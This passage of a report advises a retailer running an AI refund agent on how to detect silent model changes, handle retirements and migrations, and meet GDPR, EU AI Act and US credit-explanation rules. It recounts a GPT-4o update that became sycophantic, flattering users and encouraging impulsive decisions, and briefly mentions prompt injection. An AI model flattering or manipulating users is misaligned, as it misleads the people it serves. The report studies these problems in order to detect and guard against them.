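With OpenAI's GPT-4o, by contrast, the model itself changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch a year earlier, each with new training and all under the same name. OpenAI began releasing another update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of ChatGPT users as 500 million a week.

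The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

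OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the version because of the good results. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

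OpenAI had not announced the update to GPT-4o beforehand, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users saw the same model name throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

A similar change would be expensive in a refund agent. An agent that has become more agreeable may accept a weak excuse, or agree with a customer that the shop promised her 90 days. Customers would probably rate its replies higher, so a retailer that watched only satisfaction scores might mistake the change for an improvement.

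### How often the systems behind a name change

Until recently, OpenAI's older API gave some information about this by returning a "system fingerprint" with each response, a code identifying the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

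| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 223 | 7% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8% |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 137 | 10% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 15% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 19% |

Even the most stable snapshot had 37 fingerprints in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis are clearly right to conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference. But a changed fingerprint doesn't prove changed behaviour. OpenAI has never published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new fingerprint may mean only that the request went to a different group of machines. The study didn't compare the answers, so it can't show that any of these configurations were materially different. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

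In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the model's output instead. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider processes requests in groups and on different chips, so the researchers used a statistical test to compare the numbers from two periods.

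1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider). Do this *N* times in each period.
2. If a token is missing from one of the responses, give it the lowest log probability in that response.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. If one token moves from −0.2 to −0.5 and the only other one from −2.0 to −2.4, the result is (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35.
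5. Mix the responses from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
6. Count how often the random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If it rarely does, the model has probably changed.

In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of additional training. The researchers then queried 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They used a cruder rule in place of the random splits, flagging a change only if the difference between two neighbouring 24-response windows was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

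The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A downloaded file doesn't change, but many companies host these models, and each chooses its own software and may compress the model to save money. Most of the endpoints in the study served open-weight models, but the difference in rates is still large. The 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change in 9.7 years of combined observation, and OpenAI's 19 had none. The other 156 had 36 in about 33 years.

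No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, since the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same.

The two studies share one snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It had 129 fingerprints in spring 2026, but log-probability tracking found no change between June and December 2025. The periods differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that most fingerprint changes make little difference to the output and that a snapshot from a large provider is much steadier than the fingerprints imply. The retailer has more reason to worry about an open model on a cheap host and about its vendor's harness.

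### Why providers don't always give notice

Providers can reasonably make some changes without warning. If OpenAI had been required to give every customer 30 days' notice, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have stayed in use until late May. Announcing a newly discovered way around a safety filter before fixing it would also help attackers. Most changes are ordinary maintenance, and a company that got an email for each of 223 fingerprints would soon stop reading the emails.

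A frozen model isn't always safer for the buyer. The retailer's pinned snapshot remains vulnerable to prompt injection attacks that newer models generally resist better. The provider will also eventually retire the snapshot.

These arguments support acting before giving notice, but not staying silent afterwards. OpenAI called its failure to announce the GPT-4o update a communication error and promised to announce even subtle changes to models in ChatGPT. A provider could publish a dated entry within a day of an emergency fix. Customers would then know when to rerun their tests, and the entry wouldn't help an attacker much. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), however, advises technology companies to write into their contracts that "behavioral drift" is natural in AI systems and isn't a breach, so the retailer's lawyer should look for such wording when negotiating notice.

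### What the retailer can check for itself

The easiest precaution is for the harness to store, for every case, the model name it sent, the effort setting, and the version numbers of the system prompt, the tools and the harness itself. The harness should also set the effort explicitly instead of accepting the provider's default, which is medium for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's changelog. If refunds rise in November, the retailer can then at least use these records to rule out changes in the layers that it and its vendor control.

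A **regression test** reruns old cases to see whether the results have got worse. The retailer already has 300 complaints with known correct outcomes, and ordinary code can check whether the agent refunded the right amount. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper about research that relies on hosted models, recommends a similar approach, with a few fixed checks, a record of what was tested, and a script that anyone can rerun. These checks can be as simple as testing whether the model still fills in a tool's inputs correctly.

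Small declines are hard to see this way. If the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 92%, the retailer would expect 15 failures in 300 complaints before the change and 24 after it, and a gap that size could easily be chance. The retailer would need about 1,050 cases in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, or somewhat fewer if it uses the same cases in both runs. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a case with 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 15 cents. A run of 1,050 cases costs about $160, which the retailer could afford every week.

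A regression test also finds only the problems people thought to test for. OpenAI had many tests but none for sycophancy. The retailer's test set should include customers who argue, customers who come back after two hours, and photographs of intact kettles. The retailer should run it through the same version of the vendor's harness that real customers use, since Anthropic's staff were partly testing a different version.

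**Monitoring live results.** Gartner recommends setting an acceptable range for each automated process's results and monitoring whether they stay within it, but acknowledges that this detects a problem only after the agent has made the decisions. The refund agent handles about 667 cases a day. If 28% of them normally end in a refund, the standard deviation of the daily share is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 667), or about 1.7 percentage points. A daily share below 23% or above 33% would be about three standard deviations or more from 28%, and so would be worth investigating.

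The range will also be wrong in the week after Christmas, when more customers return things for good reasons. Gartner suggests comparing results for identical customer profiles from week to week, which helps with this. If 50 invented customers send the same complaints every Monday and suddenly get more money, the increase isn't due to seasonal returns.

**Log-probability tracking.** Checking one endpoint hourly with Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating 100 questions from an algebra test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. A survey in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's API didn't return them in March 2025. The method also can't show what has changed or whether the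 change matters, and a tracker that queries the model directly would have missed all three Claude Code changes. The method works best as an alarm that prompts the retailer to run its regression tests early.

**Substitution audits.** A host may also charge for one model and quietly use a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting this from the output text alone. Classifiers trained to tell a model from its compressed version were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test stopped working when the host sent only 20% of requests to the compressed model.

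*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer method that performs better. The auditor runs the advertised model on their own computer and measures how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. The auditor then adjusts for the host's settings and counts the answers that remain very surprising. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. It wrongly flagged an honest host in at most 6.9% of audits.

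In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. The audit almost never detected it, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can use this method on their closed models. The retailer could ask for such an audit if its vendor uses an open model from a third-party host.

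The strongest evidence is attestation, which requires the provider's help. The provider runs the model in a sealed area of the processor, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the exact software and weights loaded there. A customer can check that each answer carries a matching signature. If the provider changes anything in the sealed area, the statement changes too.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small model. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first word rose by 16%. The larger obstacle is that providers would have to build and maintain the system, and Ristea and Mavroudis write that the necessary key management doesn't yet exist for AI services. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat. Attestation also doesn't show that a model is good, since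 the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have received a valid signature just as its predecessor would.

The methods detect quite different kinds of change. The table is a rough judgement of how well each would detect changes like those described above, assuming the provider supports the method.

| Change | Regression tests | Log-probability tracking | Attestation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
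| Lower effort setting in the vendor's harness | Probably, with enough difficult cases | No | No |
| Harness loses earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Only if a test includes the pause | No | No |
| Provider retrains the model to be more agreeable | Only if a test customer argues | Probably | Yes |
| Provider alters how the model reads images | Yes, if tests include photographs | No, because the prompt is a letter | Yes |
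| Host compresses an open model | Perhaps not | Probably | Yes |

Regression tests and live monitoring are the most useful for the retailer because they also cover the vendor's harness and measure what the retailer cares about. Neither will show why the agent changed. If the weekly tests get worse and the refund share moves outside its range, the retailer should switch the agent back to writing drafts that same day and look for the cause afterwards.

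## Retired models and withdrawn access

A pinned snapshot keeps the refund agent on the same weights only until the provider stops offering the model. Deprecation is the provider's announcement that this will happen on a certain date, and until then the model works as before. Shutdown, which Anthropic calls retirement, is when requests start to fail. Withdrawal, as used here, means access ends outside the normal schedule, sometimes for a single customer.

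After a model is shut down, a harness that still sends the old model name usually gets an error, but it may get a different model instead. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, and it then pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An agent that used the old name would have kept working, but on a model its owner might never have tested.

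### How much notice providers promise

The current promises are in OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | At least 6 months | At least 60 days | "Advance notice", with no minimum number of days |
| Specialised and image models | At least 3 months | At least 60 days if publicly released | The same |
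| Preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | No separate promise | The same |
| Dates given before deprecation | None promised | "Not sooner than" dates | Earliest possible dates for some models |
| Stated exceptions | Safety or compliance concerns | None | None |
| After shutdown | Standard API refuses requests; some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Requests fail with a 404 error | Endpoint is switched off |

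OpenAI promises the longest notice, but customers can't fully rely on it. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its deprecation list doesn't explain the short notice. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

Google can also postpone a retirement. On 14 September, it moved an image model's retirement from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The change came less than three weeks before the original date, when some customers might already have hurried to meet it.

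A model's retirement date may also depend on where a company buys it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Claude. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed 20 October 2026. Products such as ChatGPT also have their own schedules. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February with 15 days' notice but kept it in the API. So the retailer needs to know both which model its agent vendor uses and which service provides it.

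Sixty days' notice is too short for the staged rollout described earlier. Two weeks of shadow running and a month at each of the two partial stages take about 75 days, and the stage in which clerks approve drafts adds more. Anthropic's recent notices have been close to the minimum, with 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Opus 4.5. The retailer should start testing a successor when it comes out rather than wait for the deprecation email.

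That email goes to the provider's customer, the agent vendor, which can pass the news on. For example, Make, which sells automation software, used *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* to tell its customers which models would stop working, when, and what to use instead. A harness can also check for a shutdown date itself, because OpenAI now includes one in the model information its API returns.

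### How late applications migrate

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what developers do with this notice. Kim searched GitHub, where developers publish code, for commits (saved changes to a program) that mentioned a retired model and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026, which Kim matched to official retirements as follows.

1. Kim listed 46 retired models and endpoints from the three providers' pages, with their shutdown dates.
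2. A commit counted as a match if its message named one of them and included a verb such as "replace" or "upgrade". Kim excluded commits by bots and commits that moved an application to the retired model instead of away from it. This left 5,139 matches, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.
3. Two people read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted the estimates for this.

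After the adjustment, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. Among all matched commits, the median came 39 days after shutdown. Popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late just as often the second time, though they fixed the problem sooner.

Migrations were late less often when the notice period was longer. Late migrations made up 89% of the total for Anthropic's models, 66% for OpenAI's models, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. In Kim's adjusted regression, the odds of migrating late are proportional to the notice period raised to the power −1.36. If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the formula predicts that about 64% would be late with 180 days' notice.

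This formula overstates the evidence that notice itself reduces late migrations. Across the 13 retirements with a known notice period, longer notice correlated only moderately with fewer late migrations (−0.53, *p* = 0.06), and 97% of migrations from one OpenAI preview model were late despite six months' notice. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, so developers may have planned for it more carefully than for a change of model name.

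The 82% also isn't a failure rate, because the two readers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied model lists. Roughly a third of all migrations were late repairs. All the projects were open source, and many had no paying customers to complain. A retailer with a service contract would probably do better, but Kim's study can't show how much better. It also leaves out applications that nobody ever fixed.

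Silent failures are more worrying for the refund agent. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error from its users. Some applications showed an apologetic chat message or an empty result, and one that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the refund agent's harness replies "Sorry, I can't help with that right now" whenever the model fails, the cases may look closed even though nobody has received a refund. The harness should keep those cases open, send them to staff and alert someone after a few failures in a row.

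Most fixes in the study were small. The median fix added 14 lines, but the median was 63 for applications with tools or agents. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, so most developers seem to have changed the model name without testing whether the new model behaved like the old one.

### Choosing and testing a replacement

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint's system uses company documents to answer questions, mostly for contact-centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired, so the team replaced the model in six steps.

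1. **Choose candidates.** The team kept only models that had passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Eleven remained.
2. **Check the output format.** The system needs answers in a fixed XML structure. OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, couldn't produce it consistently, so the team dropped them. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had similar trouble until the team added examples to its prompt.
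3. **Compare answers with the old model's.** The team counted correct answers, and separately counted how often each model answered that it didn't know. It considered an honest "I don't know" better than a confident mistake.
4. **Drop models that are worse or slower.** Three models weren't clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took too long to answer.
5. **Check style, and change the prompt if necessary.** The team looked for stock phrases such as "according to my sources" and for bad formatting.
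6. **Cover every region and function.** Qwen3-32B became the main replacement because it was cheap and available everywhere. It couldn't process files, so Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took over that work.

The third step relies on a language model to judge whether answers are correct. This judge makes mistakes too, so three people graded a sample of answers by hand. On Verint's own test questions, the judge approved an estimated 90.5% of correct answers (its true positive rate, *t*) and 37.5% of incorrect ones (its false positive rate, *f*). If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, its probability of being correct is *t* / (*t* + *f*), or about 71%, if the judge approves it, and 13% if the judge rejects it.

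The team repeated this calculation many times with plausible values of *t* and *f* to get a range for the difference between two models. Qwen3-32B was an estimated 9.8 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% range from 4.2 to 16.2. The equal starting odds are too pessimistic for a good system, so the method is better for comparing two models than for estimating either one's success rate.

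The team tried to adapt the prompt written for Claude to the new model, Nova 2 Lite, using the provider's written advice, an Amazon tool and an automatic optimiser. None of these produced a clearly better prompt, but Verint's own test set had only 51 questions, so the team could have missed a modest improvement.

The retailer could follow the same steps, but it needs harder tests. Verint's system returns text, whereas the refund agent also moves money, so the second step should include checking that the new model fills in every tool's inputs correctly. The new model may also reject settings that the old one accepted. For example, Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request sets the temperature. Before the old model is shut down, the retailer should run its test cases through it and save the results to compare with the new model's.

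### Does the agent's memory survive?

When an agent that keeps notes on past cases is replaced, its successor inherits the notes and may interpret them differently. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which each stored the same 48 invented histories. Each model then answered 160 questions per history, using either its own memory or the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

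| Form of memory | Llama with its own | Llama with Qwen's | Qwen with its own | Qwen with Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Records with fixed fields | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The fixed records moved between models with almost no loss. With free-form notes, the result depended on which model had written them. Qwen lost 13.3 points when it was given Llama's notes, while Llama gained 9.9 points from Qwen's. The swap seemed harmless when averaged over both directions, and the researchers' planned test found no general penalty for notes. But a company migrates in only one direction, so the average is of little use to it.

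Most of the loss happened before the new model read anything. Llama's notes left out more of the facts, and no reader could recover them. Rewriting the inherited notes did not bring the new model to 90% of the performance it had with its own notes in any of the 48 histories. With access to the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never reached it because it ran out of output space every time.

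Replacing the search system can cause a similar loss. Many agents find stored passages by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Rebuilding the whole index with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but rebuilding half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0. The old and new lists had the same length, so the software compared them without giving an error, even though lists from different models aren't comparable.

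The models were small, and the researchers had designed the fixed fields to suit the invented histories, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial agent. The practical advice is still sound, because fixed fields already protect the refund agent's memory against planted instructions and would also make that memory easier to move. The retailer should keep the original cases in its own system for as long as its deletion rules allow, so that a new model can rebuild what an old one left out of memory.

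### Access that ends outside the schedule

Notice periods cover planned retirements. A suspension interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic now lists the model as active, with retirement "not sooner than" 9 June 2027, and its deprecation history has no entry for the suspension. A date like this doesn't guarantee continuous service, and a company that watches only the deprecation list could miss an interruption.

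After SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of the coding tool mentioned earlier, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. The announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, came on 28 August 2026 and proposed 12 November as the date, giving 76 days' notice. That is more than Anthropic's minimum for retiring a model but much less than the six months OpenAI promises for its standard models. Other customers could go on using the same models, so no deprecation list would have warned Cursor's clients.

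The same could happen to the retailer as to those clients. If a competitor of the model provider buys the retailer's agent vendor, the refund agent may lose access to its model, even though the retailer has done nothing wrong and has no contract with the provider. This case should also be covered by the contract terms on forwarding notices and leaving the vendor, which were discussed earlier for subprocessors.

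Providers can also close a model to new customers while existing customers keep it. On 18 September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, while saying that the models weren't deprecated. In July OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A company that had chosen either service as a backup but had never used it would have been unable to switch to it.

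### Second providers, routing layers and open weights

A **second provider** is the most direct protection against losing the first. Few developers in Kim's study had one. Of the migrations that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Even with a contract and an API key in place, the second model may not be able to do the work. It may apply the refund policy differently, call tools with the wrong inputs or follow planted instructions more often, and the retailer's data terms may not cover it.

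Once the second model has completed the same shadow run as the first, the retailer can test most of this by continuously sending it 5% of live cases. That is about 1,000 cases a month, and it keeps the account active. It doesn't show whether the second provider could take all 20,000 monthly cases at short notice, perhaps on a day when many other companies are also switching. The retailer should ask for that capacity in advance and try running all its cases on the backup for a full day.

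A **routing layer** is software between the harness and several providers that lets developers change models in one place. It makes switching easier but doesn't prompt developers to switch. In Kim's study, 70% of the matched commits in projects that already had a routing layer were late, about the same as the 72% in projects without one. The median fix added 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in those without, although Kim writes that the layer makes the fix smaller. This is perhaps because projects with a layer are larger.

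Many routers can also switch to a backup automatically when a request fails. This keeps the agent running, but an outage could then move it, without notice, to a model nobody has tested with the retailer's prompt and tools. The router should only fall back to configurations that have passed the retailer's tests, and it should record each switch. Using a router also adds another company or program that can fail and may keep customers' data.

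A company can keep a copy of a model with **open weights**, and no provider can retire that copy. Verint's choice of Qwen3-32B shows that such a model can replace a commercial one for some work, though the two GPT-OSS models failed at the same job because of basic problems with output format. Companies also need to test resistance to attack separately, because one open model did very badly in Gray Swan's comparison.

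The protection also depends on who runs the model. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models, gives 14 days' notice before it removes one, which is less than Anthropic gives. The retailer would still have the weights and could move them to another host, but it would have to test the agent there because the serving software may differ. The retailer could avoid this by running the model on its own, but it would then need processors and people to maintain them.

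For the first hours after a sudden withdrawal, the retailer would have to rely on its staff. At 667 cases a day and ten minutes a case, it would need about 14 clerks working full days to keep up. If it has only four, it should decide in advance which cases they take first and what to tell the other customers.

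## What a company must be able to explain to a regulator

Regulators will rarely ask why the agent refused to refund a $48 kettle, but they may well ask why it refused credit. Suppose the retailer lets the agent offer instalment plans, and the agent rejects a customer's application to pay for a $900 fridge in 12 monthly payments of $75. The retailer then owes what is usually called "explainability", which covers four different duties.

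| Duty | Who can ask | What it means for the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | The customer | Which facts about her led to the refusal |
| General logic of the system | The customer, the regulator | Which data the system uses and how it gets from them to yes or no |
| Documentation and records | The regulator | Test results, version numbers, and the log of her application |
| A named person | The regulator, the board | The manager who answers for credit decisions |

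A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a clear letter to customers doesn't show that anyone tested the system. A retailer with thorough test records may still send customers a useless letter.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusing credit is a standard example. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

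A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it harder for the retailer to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm each refusal. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

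In that case, one company produced the score and another made the decision, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when the retailer's clerk follows the retailer's own agent. But a clerk who confirms 199 of 200 refusals without opening the file adds very little human judgement, and a regulator would probably say so. If the score comes from the agent vendor, the vendor may be making automated decisions too.

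Article 15 gives the customer a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

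The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A general description of how AI assesses credit isn't enough, and neither is sending her the algorithm, since few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

A company can't withhold the explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right. So the retailer's contract should require the vendor to supply this information, at least to an authority.

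The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention and a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if a clerk takes part in the assessment, because the directive doesn't require the processing to be solely automated.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

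Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Under Article 26, a deployer such as the retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, tell customers that the system is used in decisions about them, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask what role the AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were.

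These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers the classification of high-risk systems as well as the duties of the companies that make and use them.

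Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't change its start date. It has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect before then. A cautious lawyer would still answer a request for an explanation, because the GDPR already requires much the same one.

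If the retailer puts its credit system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether replacing a retired model counts as such a change, and the retailer is likely to replace its model fairly often.

The retailer could also take on more duties than it expects. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider. If the retailer used a vendor's customer-service agent to judge creditworthiness, it would have to write the technical documentation and carry out the risk management that the Act requires of providers. The CIO may see this as adding one more tool, so the lawyer should hear about it before anyone connects the tool.

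### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed, and they still do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the retailer must normally tell the customer about a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must also give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy Regulation B.

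The lender must give the reasons it actually used and can't leave out a principal one. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. On that last point, US law requires less than the EU court's ruling.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender can't use a complex algorithm as an excuse for vague reasons. In 2023 it wrote that ticking the nearest box on a sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't give the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the lawyer should confirm the current status of any circular before citing it. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which bind the retailer even if a circular has been withdrawn.

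If the retailer used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the customer which agency supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it with a narrower law, due to start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the new law.

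The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, insurance and lending. It doesn't list refunds and generally excludes customer-service triage, so it probably didn't apply to the refund agent until the agent began to refuse credit. Within 30 days of a refusal, the retailer must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also explain how the customer can find out the tool's name, version and developer, what kinds of data it used, and how to correct mistakes. The customer can ask for human review as far as this is commercially reasonable.

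Colorado's definition of that review is unusually careful. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply accept that output. The retailer can use the invented cases described earlier, with known errors in them, to show that its reviewers meet the last requirement.

The law also requires companies that sell tools for such decisions to tell clients within a reasonable time about updates likely to affect the tool's results, including changes to model parameters and default settings. This applies only if the seller marketed, configured or licensed the tool for these decisions. A vendor that sells a credit agent is covered, but the developer of the general-purpose model it uses may not be. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company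 60 days to fix the problem.

Regulations from California's privacy agency took effect in January 2026, and companies already using automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those tools. The rules cover financial services, including instalment plans. Companies must notify customers beforehand, let them opt out or in some cases appeal to a person, and explain on request how the tool used their data and what result it produced.

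California's rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a retailer's clerks make the decisions themselves, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's would if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor. California's privacy statute also exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which could exclude much of a lender's data from the rules, so the lawyer has to check which law covers which of the retailer's data.

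### A letter that fails and one that works

The agent might send the customer this:

> Thank you for your application. Our AI system has reviewed it carefully, and unfortunately you do not meet our internal credit criteria. We cannot share further details because the model is proprietary.

The letter falls short of legal requirements almost everywhere. Regulation B rejects reasons like "internal credit criteria." The letter mentions none of her data, so she can't exercise her GDPR right to challenge the decision. Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets, but the company would still have to describe the decision and explain her rights.

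Suppose the retailer's credit policy has two fixed limits. A customer's monthly debt payments, including the new plan, may not exceed 40% of her income after tax, and her credit report may not show a payment more than 60 days late in the past year. The retailer could then write:

> We have refused your application to pay for a $900 fridge in 12 instalments for two reasons. First, your debt payments would be too high for your income. You told us that you earn $2,400 a month after tax, and your credit report shows debt payments of $960 a month. This plan would raise those payments to $1,035, which is 43% of your income, and our limit is 40%. Second, your credit report shows a payment that was more than 60 days late in May. An automated system made this decision by comparing your income, debts and payment record with fixed limits. It did not use your messages to our assistant. We would have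 approved the plan if your other debt payments had been $885 a month or less and your report had shown no payment more than 60 days late in the past year. If any of this is wrong, or if you would like a person to review your application, you can reply to this letter. The reviewer can change the decision.

The customer can check every figure in this letter, and she knows what would have to change. With some additions, the same text can serve as the explanation in each place.

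| Law | What the retailer adds | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Where the data came from, who received them, how long the retailer keeps them, and her right to complain to the authority | Normally within a month of her request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What part the AI system played, if it did more than pass on the result | On request, probably from December 2027 |
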